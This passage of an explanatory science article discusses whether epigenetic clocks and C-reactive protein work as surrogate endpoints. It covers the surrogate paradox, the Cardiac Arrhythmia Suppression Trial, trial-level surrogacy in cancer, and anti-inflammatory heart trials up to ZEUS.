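| Original versions | 7 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Versions designed to reduce noise | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Trained on chronological age | 3 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Trained on risk of death or pace of ageing | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The first two rows divide the same 12 clocks by noise, and the last two divide them by target. Noise matters because repeating a measurement on the same person could change an original clock's result by 0.9 to 2.4 years. The less noisy versions mostly combine information from 78,464 sites, and reduce that change to between 0.3 and 0.8 years.

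Borrus and colleagues propose having more confidence in a result if it meets three criteria:

- The less noisy clocks change.
- The clocks trained on the risk of death or the pace of ageing change.
- Several clocks change in the same direction.

They also recommend averaging the change across all the clocks. Averaging reduces noise that is independent between clocks, but not any error they all share.

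### Fifty-one interventions

A larger study from the same laboratory tested which clocks change most consistently. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, calculated 16 clocks for 51 interventions, including drugs, diets, supplements and medical procedures. With all the clocks taken together, 19 interventions significantly lowered epigenetic age and five raised it. After correction for the number of tests, 13 of the decreases and three of the increases remained significant.

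DunedinPACE changed most often, falling significantly in 16 interventions and rising in one. The less noisy clocks trained on mortality also mostly fell. The original Hannum and Horvath clocks rose and fell sporadically, with no clear trend.

For each significant change in a clock, the researchers also checked whether most of the other clocks that changed significantly in the same study moved in the same direction. They did in 100% of cases for the less noisy version of PhenoAge, 90% for the less noisy GrimAge, 82% for DunedinPACE and 66% for the original Horvath clock. In the remaining 18% of cases for DunedinPACE, no other clock changed significantly, so it never contradicted the majority. These percentages ignore clocks with no significant change, so they measure agreement about direction more than agreement about whether anything happened.

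Sehgal and colleagues argue that a treatment is more credible if similar clocks change together and a second study repeats the pattern. Drugs that block TNF, a protein involved in inflammation, met both conditions in patients with arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease. Two Mediterranean diets did too, but they appear to be the two arms of the trial that Borrus and colleagues analysed, so they are not fully separate evidence. But in five studies of drugs intended to remove aged cells, some clocks rose while others fell, and one clock moved in opposite directions in different studies.

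### Whether agreement shows slower ageing

When several clocks agree, random noise is a less likely explanation. Their agreement doesn't show what the shared signal is, because the clocks in a study are formulas applied to the same samples. Many clocks can change together if a treatment alters the mixture of white blood cells or the laboratory processes the later samples differently.

Borrus and colleagues tested the influence of cell mixture by adjusting for the proportions of 12 types of blood cell. The typical effect shrank by 77% for surgery, 73% for cancer treatment and about a third for the Mediterranean diets, but did not shrink for COVID-19. The researchers reply that these adjustments don't invalidate the clocks, since the mixture of cells is part of what lets the clocks predict health. That is a good defence of the predictions, but surgery changed the clocks within a day, and it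 is hard to believe that most of that change was the kind of ageing that normally takes years.

Clocks may also agree because they use some of the same CpG sites. To test this, Borrus and colleagues compared DunedinPACE, which uses a much smaller set of sites, with the other clocks. DunedinPACE correlated better with the less noisy versions of those clocks than with the originals, which suggests that shared sites don't explain all of the agreement.

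However, clocks can share a target without sharing many sites. The clock built by Arpawong and colleagues and a newer version of GrimAge both contain an estimate of C-reactive protein, a blood protein that rises with inflammation. The two estimates share only three sites, but their correlation is 0.57. An anti-inflammatory drug could lower both clocks' readings without affecting any other change that comes with age. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their strongest results came from people with a disease, and in healthy people no clock fell significantly on average after correction for the number of tests.

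Under the one-factor model, all the clocks measure one biological age and treatments affect them only through it, so every treatment should change the clocks in the same proportions. But the newer version of GrimAge fell in 8 of 14 drug studies and changed in only one lifestyle study, while DunedinPACE fell in 8 of 15 lifestyle studies and responded to relatively few drugs. These counts of significant results don't formally test proportionality, and the studies differed in size and in participants' health, but the pattern fits several partly separate processes better than a single one. *Association between pace of aging estimated from blood DNA methylation* found weak to moderate correlations among four clocks and concluded that they were not interchangeable.

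### Whether clock sites cause ageing

A treatment might also change methylation directly. That could slow ageing only if methylation at the clocks' sites contributes to ageing. The training procedure provides no evidence about whether it does, because it selects sites that predict the target, whatever the reason. The review *Epigenetic Clocks* therefore warns that many of the sites may be bystanders.

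Mendelian randomisation can help to test whether methylation at a particular site affects lifespan. People inherit genetic variants largely at random, so a variant that raises methylation at that site can serve as a natural experiment. If people with the variant live longer or shorter lives than people without it, the methylation may be responsible. This inference requires that the variant affect lifespan only through methylation at that site.

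Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Enriched Epigenetic Age Uncouples Damage and Adaptation*, applied this method to 420,509 CpG sites and eight traits related to health and lifespan. They found thousands of sites that might be causal, but none of the seven existing clocks they examined contained significantly more of these sites than chance would predict. The method can produce errors because a variant can affect health by several routes and neighbouring sites often have similar methylation. Their further checks for such errors supported over half of the sites they had identified for each trait.

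The finding is evidence against trying to slow ageing by resetting the sites in a clock. Clocks could still be good markers, since a by-product of ageing can be an excellent marker of it.

Some methylation changes may be protective. In *The meaning of adaptation in aging*, Ogrodnik and Gladyshev (2023) argue that many features usually described as causes of ageing, possibly including epigenetic changes, are adaptations to it. A treatment that blocked a useful adaptation could lower a clock's age estimate while harming the person. Ying and colleagues therefore built one clock from age-related changes that seem harmful and another from changes that seem protective. A higher reading on the first clock was associated with a higher risk of death.

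### Clocks as predictors

The best evidence for clocks is that they predict who will die. Kuo, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, followed 699 adults in Italy for up to 24 years, during which 396 died. Among people of the same age and sex, those whose GrimAge was one standard deviation higher at the start had a 38% higher death rate. The increase was 23% for DunedinPACE, 22% for PhenoAge and 6% for the Horvath clock, though the Horvath result could easily be chance.

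Kuo and colleagues also measured methylation two or three times in each person. Among people with the same starting value, a faster rise in several of the clocks predicted a higher risk of death. This result answers the objection that clocks reflect only differences fixed early in life. It makes clocks useful for identifying people at risk and is a reason to take a change in a clock seriously.

But nobody assigned these people to have faster or slower clocks. If an illness both raised a clock and shortened life, the clock could predict death even if lowering it did nothing. Researchers need to follow treated and untreated people until enough of them have died to find out whether a treatment that lowers the clocks also lengthens life. Borrus and colleagues point out that no anti-ageing treatment has definitively extended human lifespan, so researchers don't yet have a case of slower human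 ageing on which to test the clocks. Anyone who reports a lower clock in place of longer survival is using it as a surrogate endpoint (see "When a treatment improves the marker but not the outcome").

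## When a treatment improves the marker but not the outcome

A surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers use in a trial instead of the outcome that matters to patients. Examples include epigenetic clocks in trials of anti-ageing treatments and blood pressure in trials of drugs meant to prevent heart attacks. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, because a drug can change every patient's blood pressure within weeks, while only a few patients have a heart attack in a year.

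US regulators approve some drugs because of their effect on a surrogate marker, with mixed results. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) mentions two cases. The diabetes drug Jardiance won approval because it lowered blood glucose, and later results showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. Aducanumab won approval for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaque in the brain, but the evidence never established that it helped patients, and the manufacturer eventually withdrew it.

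### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A marker is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Prentice's criterion is that, for patients with the same S, the outcome does not depend on the treatment:

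Pr(Y | S, T) = Pr(Y | S)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so Pr(Y | S) must differ from Pr(Y).

If the criterion holds, the treatment cannot affect the outcome Y without affecting the surrogate S. The probability of an outcome in either arm of the trial is the sum, over all values s, of Pr(Y | S = s) × Pr(S = s | T). If the treatment does not change the distribution of S, every term is the same in both arms, so the sum is too. Inferring a change in Y from a change in S also requires that S predict Y. Even then, Prentice had to exclude treatments whose effects on S raise some patients' risk by exactly as much as they lower others'.

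The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considers trials of breast cancer screening that count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis hardly ever die of breast cancer. Otherwise screening could save lives among those women without the trial detecting it. But the definition also has to be narrow enough that, after an advanced diagnosis, screened and unscreened women are equally likely to die.

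A marker can also meet the criterion for one treatment but not another. How much people smoke might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but it would be useless in a trial of a drug that prevents the cancer in smokers.

### A perfect correlation can still mislead

Researchers often defend a surrogate by pointing to its strong correlation with the outcome. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) examines the extreme case, in which the correlation is perfect within each arm of a trial. On a graph of outcome against surrogate, the patients in each arm then lie on a straight line, but the lines for the two arms can have different slopes.

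Suppose high values of both S and Y are bad, and that Y = S in the control group and Y = 2S in the treated group. If the treatment lowers the average S from 10 to 7, the average Y rises from 10 to 14. A researcher who measured only S would conclude that the treatment worked. Prentice's criterion rules this out because it requires both groups to lie on the same line. Researchers who knew both lines in advance could also predict the outcome correctly, but Baker and Kramer think this is rarely possible, because each new treatment is likely to have its own line.

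The slopes can differ when a surrogate combines things that have different effects, as total cholesterol does. Baker and Kramer's example is adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Suppose that 30 of every 100 untreated patients have an adenoma, that 6 of those 30 have a dangerous one, and that half of the dangerous ones become cancer, so 3 patients get cancer. A drug that reduced the number with adenomas from 30 to 20 by removing only harmless ones would prevent no cancers. If the drug also raised the number with dangerous adenomas, to 8 of the 20, then 4 patients would get cancer even though fewer had adenomas.

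In a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, fewer men developed cancer on the drug than on a placebo, but more developed high-grade tumours, which are more likely to kill. The results seemed to fit this pattern, but tumour grade is itself only a surrogate for death, and long-term follow-up did not find more deaths from prostate cancer among the men who took finasteride.

### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

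The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen in at least three ways. In the examples below, higher values of the surrogate S and the outcome Y are better, and T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated patients.

First, the treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose it raises S by 1, each unit of S adds 2 to Y, and the treatment also directly subtracts 3 from Y. The net effect on Y is 2 − 3 = −1. If U is the value S would have without treatment, then

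S = T + U

Y = 2S − 3T

Second, the surrogate and the outcome may have a common cause. Let U now be the patient's underlying health, which improves both S and Y, and suppose that S itself does some harm:

S = T + U

Y = 3U − S

Healthier patients have higher values of both S and Y, so the two correlate. The treatment raises S without improving the patient's health, and therefore lowers Y by 1.

| U | S untreated | Y untreated | S treated | Y treated |
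|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The table is correct for both examples. Since U = S − T, the second formula for Y becomes 3(S − T) − S = 2S − 3T, the same as the first. A trial of this treatment that measured only S and Y could therefore show that the surrogate had failed, but not why. The reason matters for the next treatment, because a drug that raised S by 1 and did nothing else would add 2 to Y in the first example and subtract 1 in the second.

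Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, could be a real case of either kind. It makes the heart contract more forcefully, and early studies found that it improved the heart's output and patients' ability to exercise, both of which correlate with longer survival. But *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a later trial in which 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on a placebo. The drug may have had a separate toxic effect. Or high output may mostly be a sign of a healthy heart, and forcing a failing heart to work harder may damage it.

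The third route doesn't require direct harm or a common cause. Suppose patients recover (Y = 1) only if S is at least 2. Among untreated patients, two thirds have S = 0 and one third have S = 2, so the average is 0.67 and a third of them recover. All treated patients have S = 1, so their average is higher, but none of them recover. Y depends only on S here, so the paradox occurs even though Prentice's criterion holds. The criterion ensures that any effect on the outcome will show up somewhere in the distribution of S, but it doesn't ensure that a higher average S is better.

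*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives a less extreme example in which the treatment again works only through the surrogate. The treatment raises the probability of a good surrogate result by 62 percentage points, and a good surrogate result raises the probability of a good outcome by 30 points on average. Yet the treatment lowers the probability of a good outcome by 5 points. This can happen because the people whose surrogate improves may not be the people who benefit from the improvement.

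### Conditions that exclude the paradox

In a 2013 paper, VanderWeele discussed these routes and conditions sufficient to rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a version with three conditions. S₁ and Y₁ are a patient's surrogate and outcome with treatment, and S₀ and Y₀ are the same without it.

1. In each arm, patients with a higher surrogate do at least as well. Pr(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) and Pr(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) never fall as s rises.
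2. The treatment makes it at least as likely that the surrogate exceeds any given value: Pr(S₁ > s) ≥ Pr(S₀ > s) for every s.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: Pr(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ Pr(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s).

These conditions are enough because we can get from the untreated group to the treated group in two steps. First, we change the untreated group's surrogate values to those of the treated group, keeping the untreated relationship between S and Y. The average outcome can't get worse, by the first two conditions. Then we replace the untreated relationship with the treated one. The average can't get worse here either, by the third condition.

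The examples of direct harm and a common cause both violate the third condition. At S = 1, for instance, an untreated patient has Y = 2 and a treated patient has Y = −1. The example with a recovery threshold violates the second condition, because the treatment reduces the probability that S exceeds 1 from one third to zero.

Researchers can check all three conditions in a randomised trial that measures both S and Y, even if they don't know the common causes. But as *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) points out, after such a trial they already know whether the paradox occurred in it. They need the conditions for the next trial, which measures only S. There they can check the second condition, but they have to assume that the other two still hold.

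Hsiao and colleagues propose measuring how much depends on this assumption. They take the relationship between surrogate and outcome from the earlier trial, generate many altered versions of it, and apply each version to the surrogate values in the new trial. The surrogate result is fairly safe to rely on if only drastic alterations imply that the treatment is harmful, but not if slight ones do. Someone with medical knowledge still has to judge how large an alteration is plausible for the new drug.

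The conditions also rule out harm only on average. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which the probability of a good outcome is 50% with a low surrogate and 75% with a high one, in both arms. The treatment never lowers anyone's surrogate and raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. All three conditions hold, but the treatment harms 23.5% of patients. Warfarin carries this kind of risk, because it prevents strokes but causes fatal bleeding in some patients.

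### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have premature heartbeats that start in the ventricles. Fleming and DeMets report that such irregular rhythms were associated with almost four times the risk of death from heart complications, so doctors expected suppressing them to save lives. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them effectively. US regulators approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had yet tested whether they reduced deaths.

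The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in June 1987. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients could enter if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature ventricular beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, all patients first took the drugs openly so that doctors could identify those who responded. Only responders were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. This stage was double-blind, so neither patients nor their doctors knew who received which.

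The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part in April 1989 because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

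Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die. The investigators kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when excess deaths led them to stop that part early too.

Only responders, patients whose premature beats had been suppressed by a drug, entered the randomised phase, so a failure to suppress the beats can't explain the deaths. But the trial randomised only who got a drug, so it does not show that the beats are harmless. It also could not determine the mechanism behind the deaths. The drugs may have caused direct harm by triggering more dangerous rhythms. The beats may also have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, which would explain why suppressing them did not produce enough benefit to outweigh the harm.

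### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial can expose a bad surrogate, but it takes several to find out how well a surrogate predicts the effects of treatments. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, separate two questions. Patient-level surrogacy means that patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes. Trial-level surrogacy means that the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. To measure the second, researchers treat each randomised comparison as one data point and fit a line:

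effect on Y = α + β × (effect on S) + scatter

*A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model* explains that for a perfect surrogate, α is zero, β is not zero and there is no scatter. The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in effects on Y that the effects on S account for.

In breast cancer, one surrogate predicts how individual patients fare but barely predicts how much a treatment helps them. Some patients receive drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the removed tissue, the patient has had a pathological complete response. A 2014 analysis pooled 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of events such as recurrence or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from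 0 to 0.25, so how much a treatment increased complete responses barely predicted how much it prolonged survival without such events.

Common causes can explain part of this gap. Patients with less dangerous tumours may be more likely both to have a complete response and to stay free of cancer, whichever drug they receive. Buyse and colleagues think an even more important explanation is that doctors often change the treatment after seeing the surrogate. Suppose 90% of patients with a complete response survive, compared with 60% of the others. If drug A produces a complete response in 50% of patients and drug B in 30%, then 75% of patients on A survive and 69% on B. Suppose doctors then give more aggressive treatment to everyone without a complete response, which raises their survival to 80%. Overall survival becomes 85% on A and 83% on B, so the difference between the drugs shrinks from 6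 percentage points to 2, even though a complete response still predicts survival.

Critics of the 2014 analysis objected that it included only 12 trials, mixed different types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments. The concern about size is reasonable. If a drug increases complete responses by 10 percentage points, and each one improves a patient's chance of survival by 20 points, overall survival rises by only 2 points, which a trial can easily miss. So the low R² doesn't prove that complete responses have no effect on survival. But the patient-level association isn't enough to make complete response a surrogate, as some critics concluded it was. US regulators accept complete response as grounds for accelerated approval but require evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

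A high trial-level R² doesn't show that the surrogate causes the outcome. A by-product of a disease can predict the effects of drugs that act on the disease, because the by-product and the outcome both change when the disease does. But it will fail to predict the outcome for a drug that acts on the by-product directly.

### A surrogate that has held up

Some surrogates predict treatment effects well. One is disease-free survival, the time until cancer returns or the patient dies, in early breast cancer with high levels of the growth-signal receptor HER2. Buyse and colleagues report an analysis of eight randomised trials, with 21,480 patients, that tested HER2-targeted treatment after surgery. The patient-level correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival was 0.90. The trial-level R² was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00) after the researchers excluded one outlying trial.

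This surrogate saves a lot of time, because 20% of the patients had a recurrence or died within about 6 years, while it took about 13 years for 20% to die. It also has two advantages over premature heartbeats. First, a recurrence is a late step towards death from breast cancer, so there are fewer ways for a treatment to affect survival without affecting recurrence. Second, deaths count as events in disease-free survival, so a drug that killed patients by some other route would also worsen disease-free survival. That overlap also accounts for some of the correlation.

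Blood pressure is another well-supported surrogate, at least for some drugs. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, count it as validated for drugs that treat high blood pressure, but warn that a surrogate validated for one drug may not be valid for a different class of drugs, or even for another drug in the same class. For example, statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but Baker and Kramer note that hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowered cholesterol and, in a randomised trial, increased heart attacks and other cardiac events.

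Changes in medical care can also weaken a surrogate. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers once used the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies as a surrogate for overall survival. The trial-level R² was 0.98 in 10 trials from a period when patients had few further treatment options, but 0.46 in a more recent analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the further treatments now available affect survival after the surrogate has been recorded.

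Evidence from older drugs is weakest for a drug that works in a new way, because the new drug may affect patients' outcomes without changing the surrogate, or have side effects that the older drugs lacked. Such a drug needs trials that measure those outcomes. Researchers have run trials of this kind on anti-inflammatory drugs for heart disease (see "C-reactive protein and inflammation in heart disease").

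## C-reactive protein and inflammation in heart disease

In atherosclerosis, cholesterol-rich deposits called plaques build up in artery walls. White blood cells move into the plaques and inflame them. If an inflamed plaque in a coronary artery ruptures, a clot can form and cause a heart attack. Most plaques never cause one. Topol (2026) estimates in *The Coronary Artery Inflammation Controversy* that about 50 Americans have coronary atherosclerosis for each one who has a heart attack. Doctors therefore want to know whose arteries are inflamed, but for decades pathologists could see the inflammation only in tissue from operations and autopsies.

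The usual substitute is a blood test for C-reactive protein (CRP). The liver makes CRP when a signalling protein called interleukin-6 (IL-6) reaches it, and another signalling protein, interleukin-1β (IL-1β), prompts cells to release IL-6:

inflamed tissue → IL-1β → IL-6 → CRP

The hidden process is inflammation in the artery wall, and CRP is the marker. But Topol points out that inflammation elsewhere in the body, such as from a cold or an inflamed joint, also raises CRP.

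### The association with heart attacks

In 2010 the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration pooled 54 studies that had followed 160,309 people with no history of vascular disease. Among people of the same age and sex, those with three times as much CRP had a 63% higher risk of coronary heart disease. Adjusting for smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other standard risk factors reduced the difference to 37%, and also adjusting for fibrinogen, another blood protein that rises with inflammation, reduced it to 23%.

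CRP was a useful predictor, but it was weak evidence about arteries in particular, because it predicted other deaths about as well as vascular ones. After adjustment for standard risk factors, people with three times as much CRP were 55% more likely to die of vascular disease and 54% more likely to die of something else. CRP could have been a by-product of inflamed arteries, or smoking and obesity could have raised both CRP and the risk of a heart attack. Some researchers suspected that CRP itself damaged arteries, since it is present in plaques.

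JUPITER (2008), an early trial, gave a statin or a placebo to 17,802 people with CRP of at least 2 mg/L and unremarkable cholesterol. The statin lowered CRP by 37% and cardiovascular events by 44%, but it also halved LDL cholesterol. Because the statin was a fat-handed intervention, meaning it changed more than one possible cause, the trial could not show whether events fell because of lower CRP, less inflammation or lower LDL.

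### Mendelian randomisation

Mendelian randomisation, which Ying and colleagues used to look for methylation sites that affect health and lifespan, can also test whether CRP contributes to heart disease. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes one to each child. If one copy raises CRP, the children who inherit it have higher CRP throughout their lives, for a reason unrelated to whether they later smoke or gain weight.

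The method depends on three assumptions:

- **The variant changes the marker.** Researchers can check this directly. If the change is tiny, they need an enormous sample.
- **The variant is independent of other causes of the disease.** Ancestry can violate this, if a variant is more common in a population that has more heart disease for other reasons. Researchers usually compare people of similar ancestry.
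- **The variant affects the disease only through the marker.** Many variants have several effects, which geneticists call pleiotropy, and a variant may also be inherited together with a neighbour that does something else. Data can expose some violations but cannot prove that there are none.

If these hold and the effects are linear, dividing the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the marker gives the marker's effect on the disease. For example, if a variant raises a marker by 0.2 units and the risk of disease by 1 percentage point, each unit of the marker adds 5 percentage points to the risk.

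The answer applies to a small inherited difference that lasts from conception. A drug makes a large change late in life, when the damage may already be done. The body may also compensate for an inherited difference as it develops, but it can't do this for a drug started at 65.

### Variants that separate CRP from IL-6

The CRP Coronary Heart Disease Genetics Collaboration (2011) studied four variants in the gene for CRP in 194,418 people, including 46,557 with coronary heart disease. Each copy of a variant changed CRP by up to 30%, and the variants were not associated with other risk factors. The estimated risk ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13) when genetic differences raised CRP roughly threefold. The corresponding risk ratio for measured CRP in the same project was 1.33.

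CRP itself therefore contributes little or nothing to heart disease, and a drug that removed only CRP would probably not prevent heart attacks. The study provided no evidence against inflammation as a cause, because a variant in the CRP gene changes only the last step of the chain.

Variants in the gene for the IL-6 receptor, the protein through which cells respond to IL-6, act one step earlier. In 2012 a collaboration combined 82 studies with 204,930 people, including 51,441 with coronary heart disease. Each copy of a common variant that weakens the response to IL-6 lowered CRP by 7.5% and the risk of coronary heart disease by 3.4% (confidence interval 1.8% to 5.0%). It also raised the amount of IL-6 in the blood by about 15%, probably because cells with fewer receptors remove less of it. Someone who used blood IL-6 as the marker of IL-6 signalling would therefore have got the direction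 of the effect wrong.

Suppose the receptor variant prevented heart disease only by lowering CRP. Dividing its effect on heart disease by its effect on CRP, both on a logarithmic scale, would then imply that tripling CRP raises the risk by about 60%. The CRP variants rule out an increase of more than 13%. So unless the receptor variant has an unrelated effect on the heart, IL-6 signalling must affect heart disease by a route that bypasses CRP. This was good evidence that IL-6 affects heart disease, but it did not show where in the body IL-6 has this effect.

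In *IL6 genetic perturbation mimicking IL-6 inhibition is associated with lower cardiometabolic risk*, Zhang, Omarov and colleagues (2025) looked for variants near the gene for IL-6, because new drugs were being designed to block IL-6 rather than its receptor. They chose 12 variants by their effect on CRP. A combination that lowered CRP by 24% was associated with 8% lower odds of coronary artery disease (odds ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95) and 20% lower odds of disease in the arteries of the limbs.

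Zhang and colleagues validated the variants by comparing their effects with those of ziltivekimab, an antibody that binds IL-6. Across eight blood measures, including fibrinogen and several kinds of cholesterol particle, the genetic effects closely matched the drug's (r² = 0.82). The liver makes or regulates most of the eight, so the match could reflect IL-6 signalling in the liver alone, not in the arteries. A better check was that the variants also lowered the risk of rheumatoid arthritis and polymyalgia rheumatica, two diseases that IL-6 drugs treat.

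### Canakinumab, methotrexate and colchicine

CANTOS, published in 2017, was the first large trial to show that an anti-inflammatory drug could prevent heart attacks without lowering cholesterol. It enrolled 10,061 people with a previous heart attack and CRP of at least 2 mg/L. Every three months they received a placebo or one of three doses of canakinumab, an antibody against IL-1β. Over a median of 3.7 years, the main outcome (heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease) occurred at a rate of 4.50 per 100 people a year on the placebo, 4.11 on the lowest dose, 3.86 on the middle dose and 3.90 on the highest. Fatal infections were more common on canakinumab (0.31 against 0.18 per 100 people a year), and overall mortality did not clearly differ.

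CANTOS showed that blocking IL-1β prevents some cardiovascular events in people like those it enrolled. Less inflammation in the arteries is the most natural explanation, since CRP itself was no longer a plausible cause. But the main trial did not measure inflammation in anyone's arteries.

In later analyses of CANTOS, patients whose CRP was below 2 mg/L after the first dose of canakinumab had 25% fewer events than patients on placebo, while the other treated patients had no clear benefit. NephJC's *ZEUS-A thunderous null result for IL-6 inhibition* (2026) describes a similar analysis, in which the benefit seemed proportional to the fall in IL-6. These results encouraged the idea that canakinumab worked by lowering IL-6. However, patients were randomly assigned to receive canakinumab or placebo, not to have a larger or smaller fall in IL-6 or CRP. Patients with milder disease might both respond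 more and have fewer heart attacks, and statistical adjustment can account for differences in severity only as far as researchers have measured them.

CIRT (2019) tested low-dose methotrexate, a standard arthritis drug, in 4,786 people with coronary disease and either diabetes or metabolic syndrome. There were 201 cardiovascular events on methotrexate and 207 on placebo. The drug did not lower IL-1β, IL-6 or CRP, so the trial could not test whether lowering them helps. It did show that a drug can reduce inflammation in joints without protecting the heart, which is a reason not to treat "inflammation" as a single quantity that every anti-inflammatory drug lowers.

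Trials of colchicine, an old gout drug that interferes with white blood cells in several ways, have produced mixed results. COLCOT (2019) compared it with a placebo in 4,745 people who had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days. Cardiovascular events occurred in 5.5% of those on colchicine and 7.1% of those on placebo. In LoDoCo2 (2020), a trial of 5,522 people with stable coronary disease, the rates were 6.8% on colchicine and 9.6% on placebo. CLEAR SYNERGY (2025), the largest of the three, enrolled 7,062 people soon after a heart attack and found almost no difference, with rates of 9.1% on colchicine and 9.3% on placebo. Much of that trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have disrupted treatment and follow-up.

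CRP did not predict which colchicine trial would succeed. In CLEAR SYNERGY, colchicine did not reduce cardiovascular events, although CRP was about 30% lower on colchicine than on placebo after three months. COLCOT found fewer events on colchicine, but in a subgroup of 207 patients, CRP fell by 70% on colchicine and 67% on placebo as people recovered from their heart attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The subgroup was small, but the comparison does not support using CRP as a surrogate endpoint for colchicine.

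### Ziltivekimab

By 2020 the case for blocking IL-6 directly was strong, because the genetic studies implicated it and canakinumab had worked one step earlier in the chain. The early RESCUE trial gave ziltivekimab or a placebo to 264 people with chronic kidney disease and raised CRP. According to the American College of Cardiology's *IL-6 as a Predictor of CV Risk Assessment* (2026), the three doses lowered CRP by 77%, 88% and 92% without significantly disturbing blood lipids. The fall in CRP showed that the drug blocked IL-6 signalling to the liver.

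The large trial, ZEUS, tested ziltivekimab at the middle dose, 15 mg a month. Campbell (2026), in *ZEUS*, reports the results that the investigators published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2026. The double-blind trial ran at 757 sites in 38 countries. Its 6,376 participants had atherosclerosis, chronic kidney disease and CRP of at least 2 mg/L. After two years, free IL-6 had fallen by 76 percentage points more on ziltivekimab than on placebo, and CRP by 64 points more.

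Over a median of 33 months, 561 of 3,184 people on ziltivekimab (17.6%) and 565 of 3,192 on placebo (17.7%) had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). Death rates from all causes were also nearly equal, at 16.9% and 17.0%, and the drug did not protect the kidneys.

| Trial | Drug | CRP compared with placebo | Hazard ratio for events (95% interval) |
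|---|---|---|---|
| CANTOS | Canakinumab, middle dose | 37 points lower | 0.85 (0.74–0.98) |
| CIRT | Methotrexate | Not lower | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| COLCOT | Colchicine | No clear difference (subgroup) | 0.77 (0.61–0.96) |
| CLEAR SYNERGY | Colchicine | About 30% lower | 0.99 (0.85–1.16) |
| ZEUS | Ziltivekimab | 64 points lower | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |

The trials counted slightly different events and enrolled different patients, so the table can't be used to rank the drugs. Still, the drug that lowered CRP the most had no detectable benefit.

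In September 2026, Novo Nordisk stopped two trials of its drug ziltivekimab in heart failure early. HERMES counted cardiovascular deaths and urgent treatment for heart failure, while ATHENA, according to Clinical Trials Arena, measured quality of life and other aspects of heart failure. Novo had still planned to continue HERMES when it announced in July that ZEUS had failed. Wingrove's *Novo scraps two more heart drug trials, further dimming growth beyond obesity* reports that the company stopped both trials because an independent committee monitoring the data saw a "low likelihood" that either would turn out differently from ZEUS. Their failure adds little evidence about plaques, because heart failure is a different disease, although atherosclerosis often leads to it.

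### Whether CRP still tracked the artery

One explanation of the ZEUS result is that CRP reflected IL-6 signalling in the liver rather than inflammation in the arteries. Inflamed tissue raises CRP through IL-6, so a drug that blocks IL-6 lowers CRP whether or not it reduces the inflammation. Rheumatologists know this problem from tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that blocks the IL-6 receptor, because patients who take it can have a serious infection while their CRP stays low.

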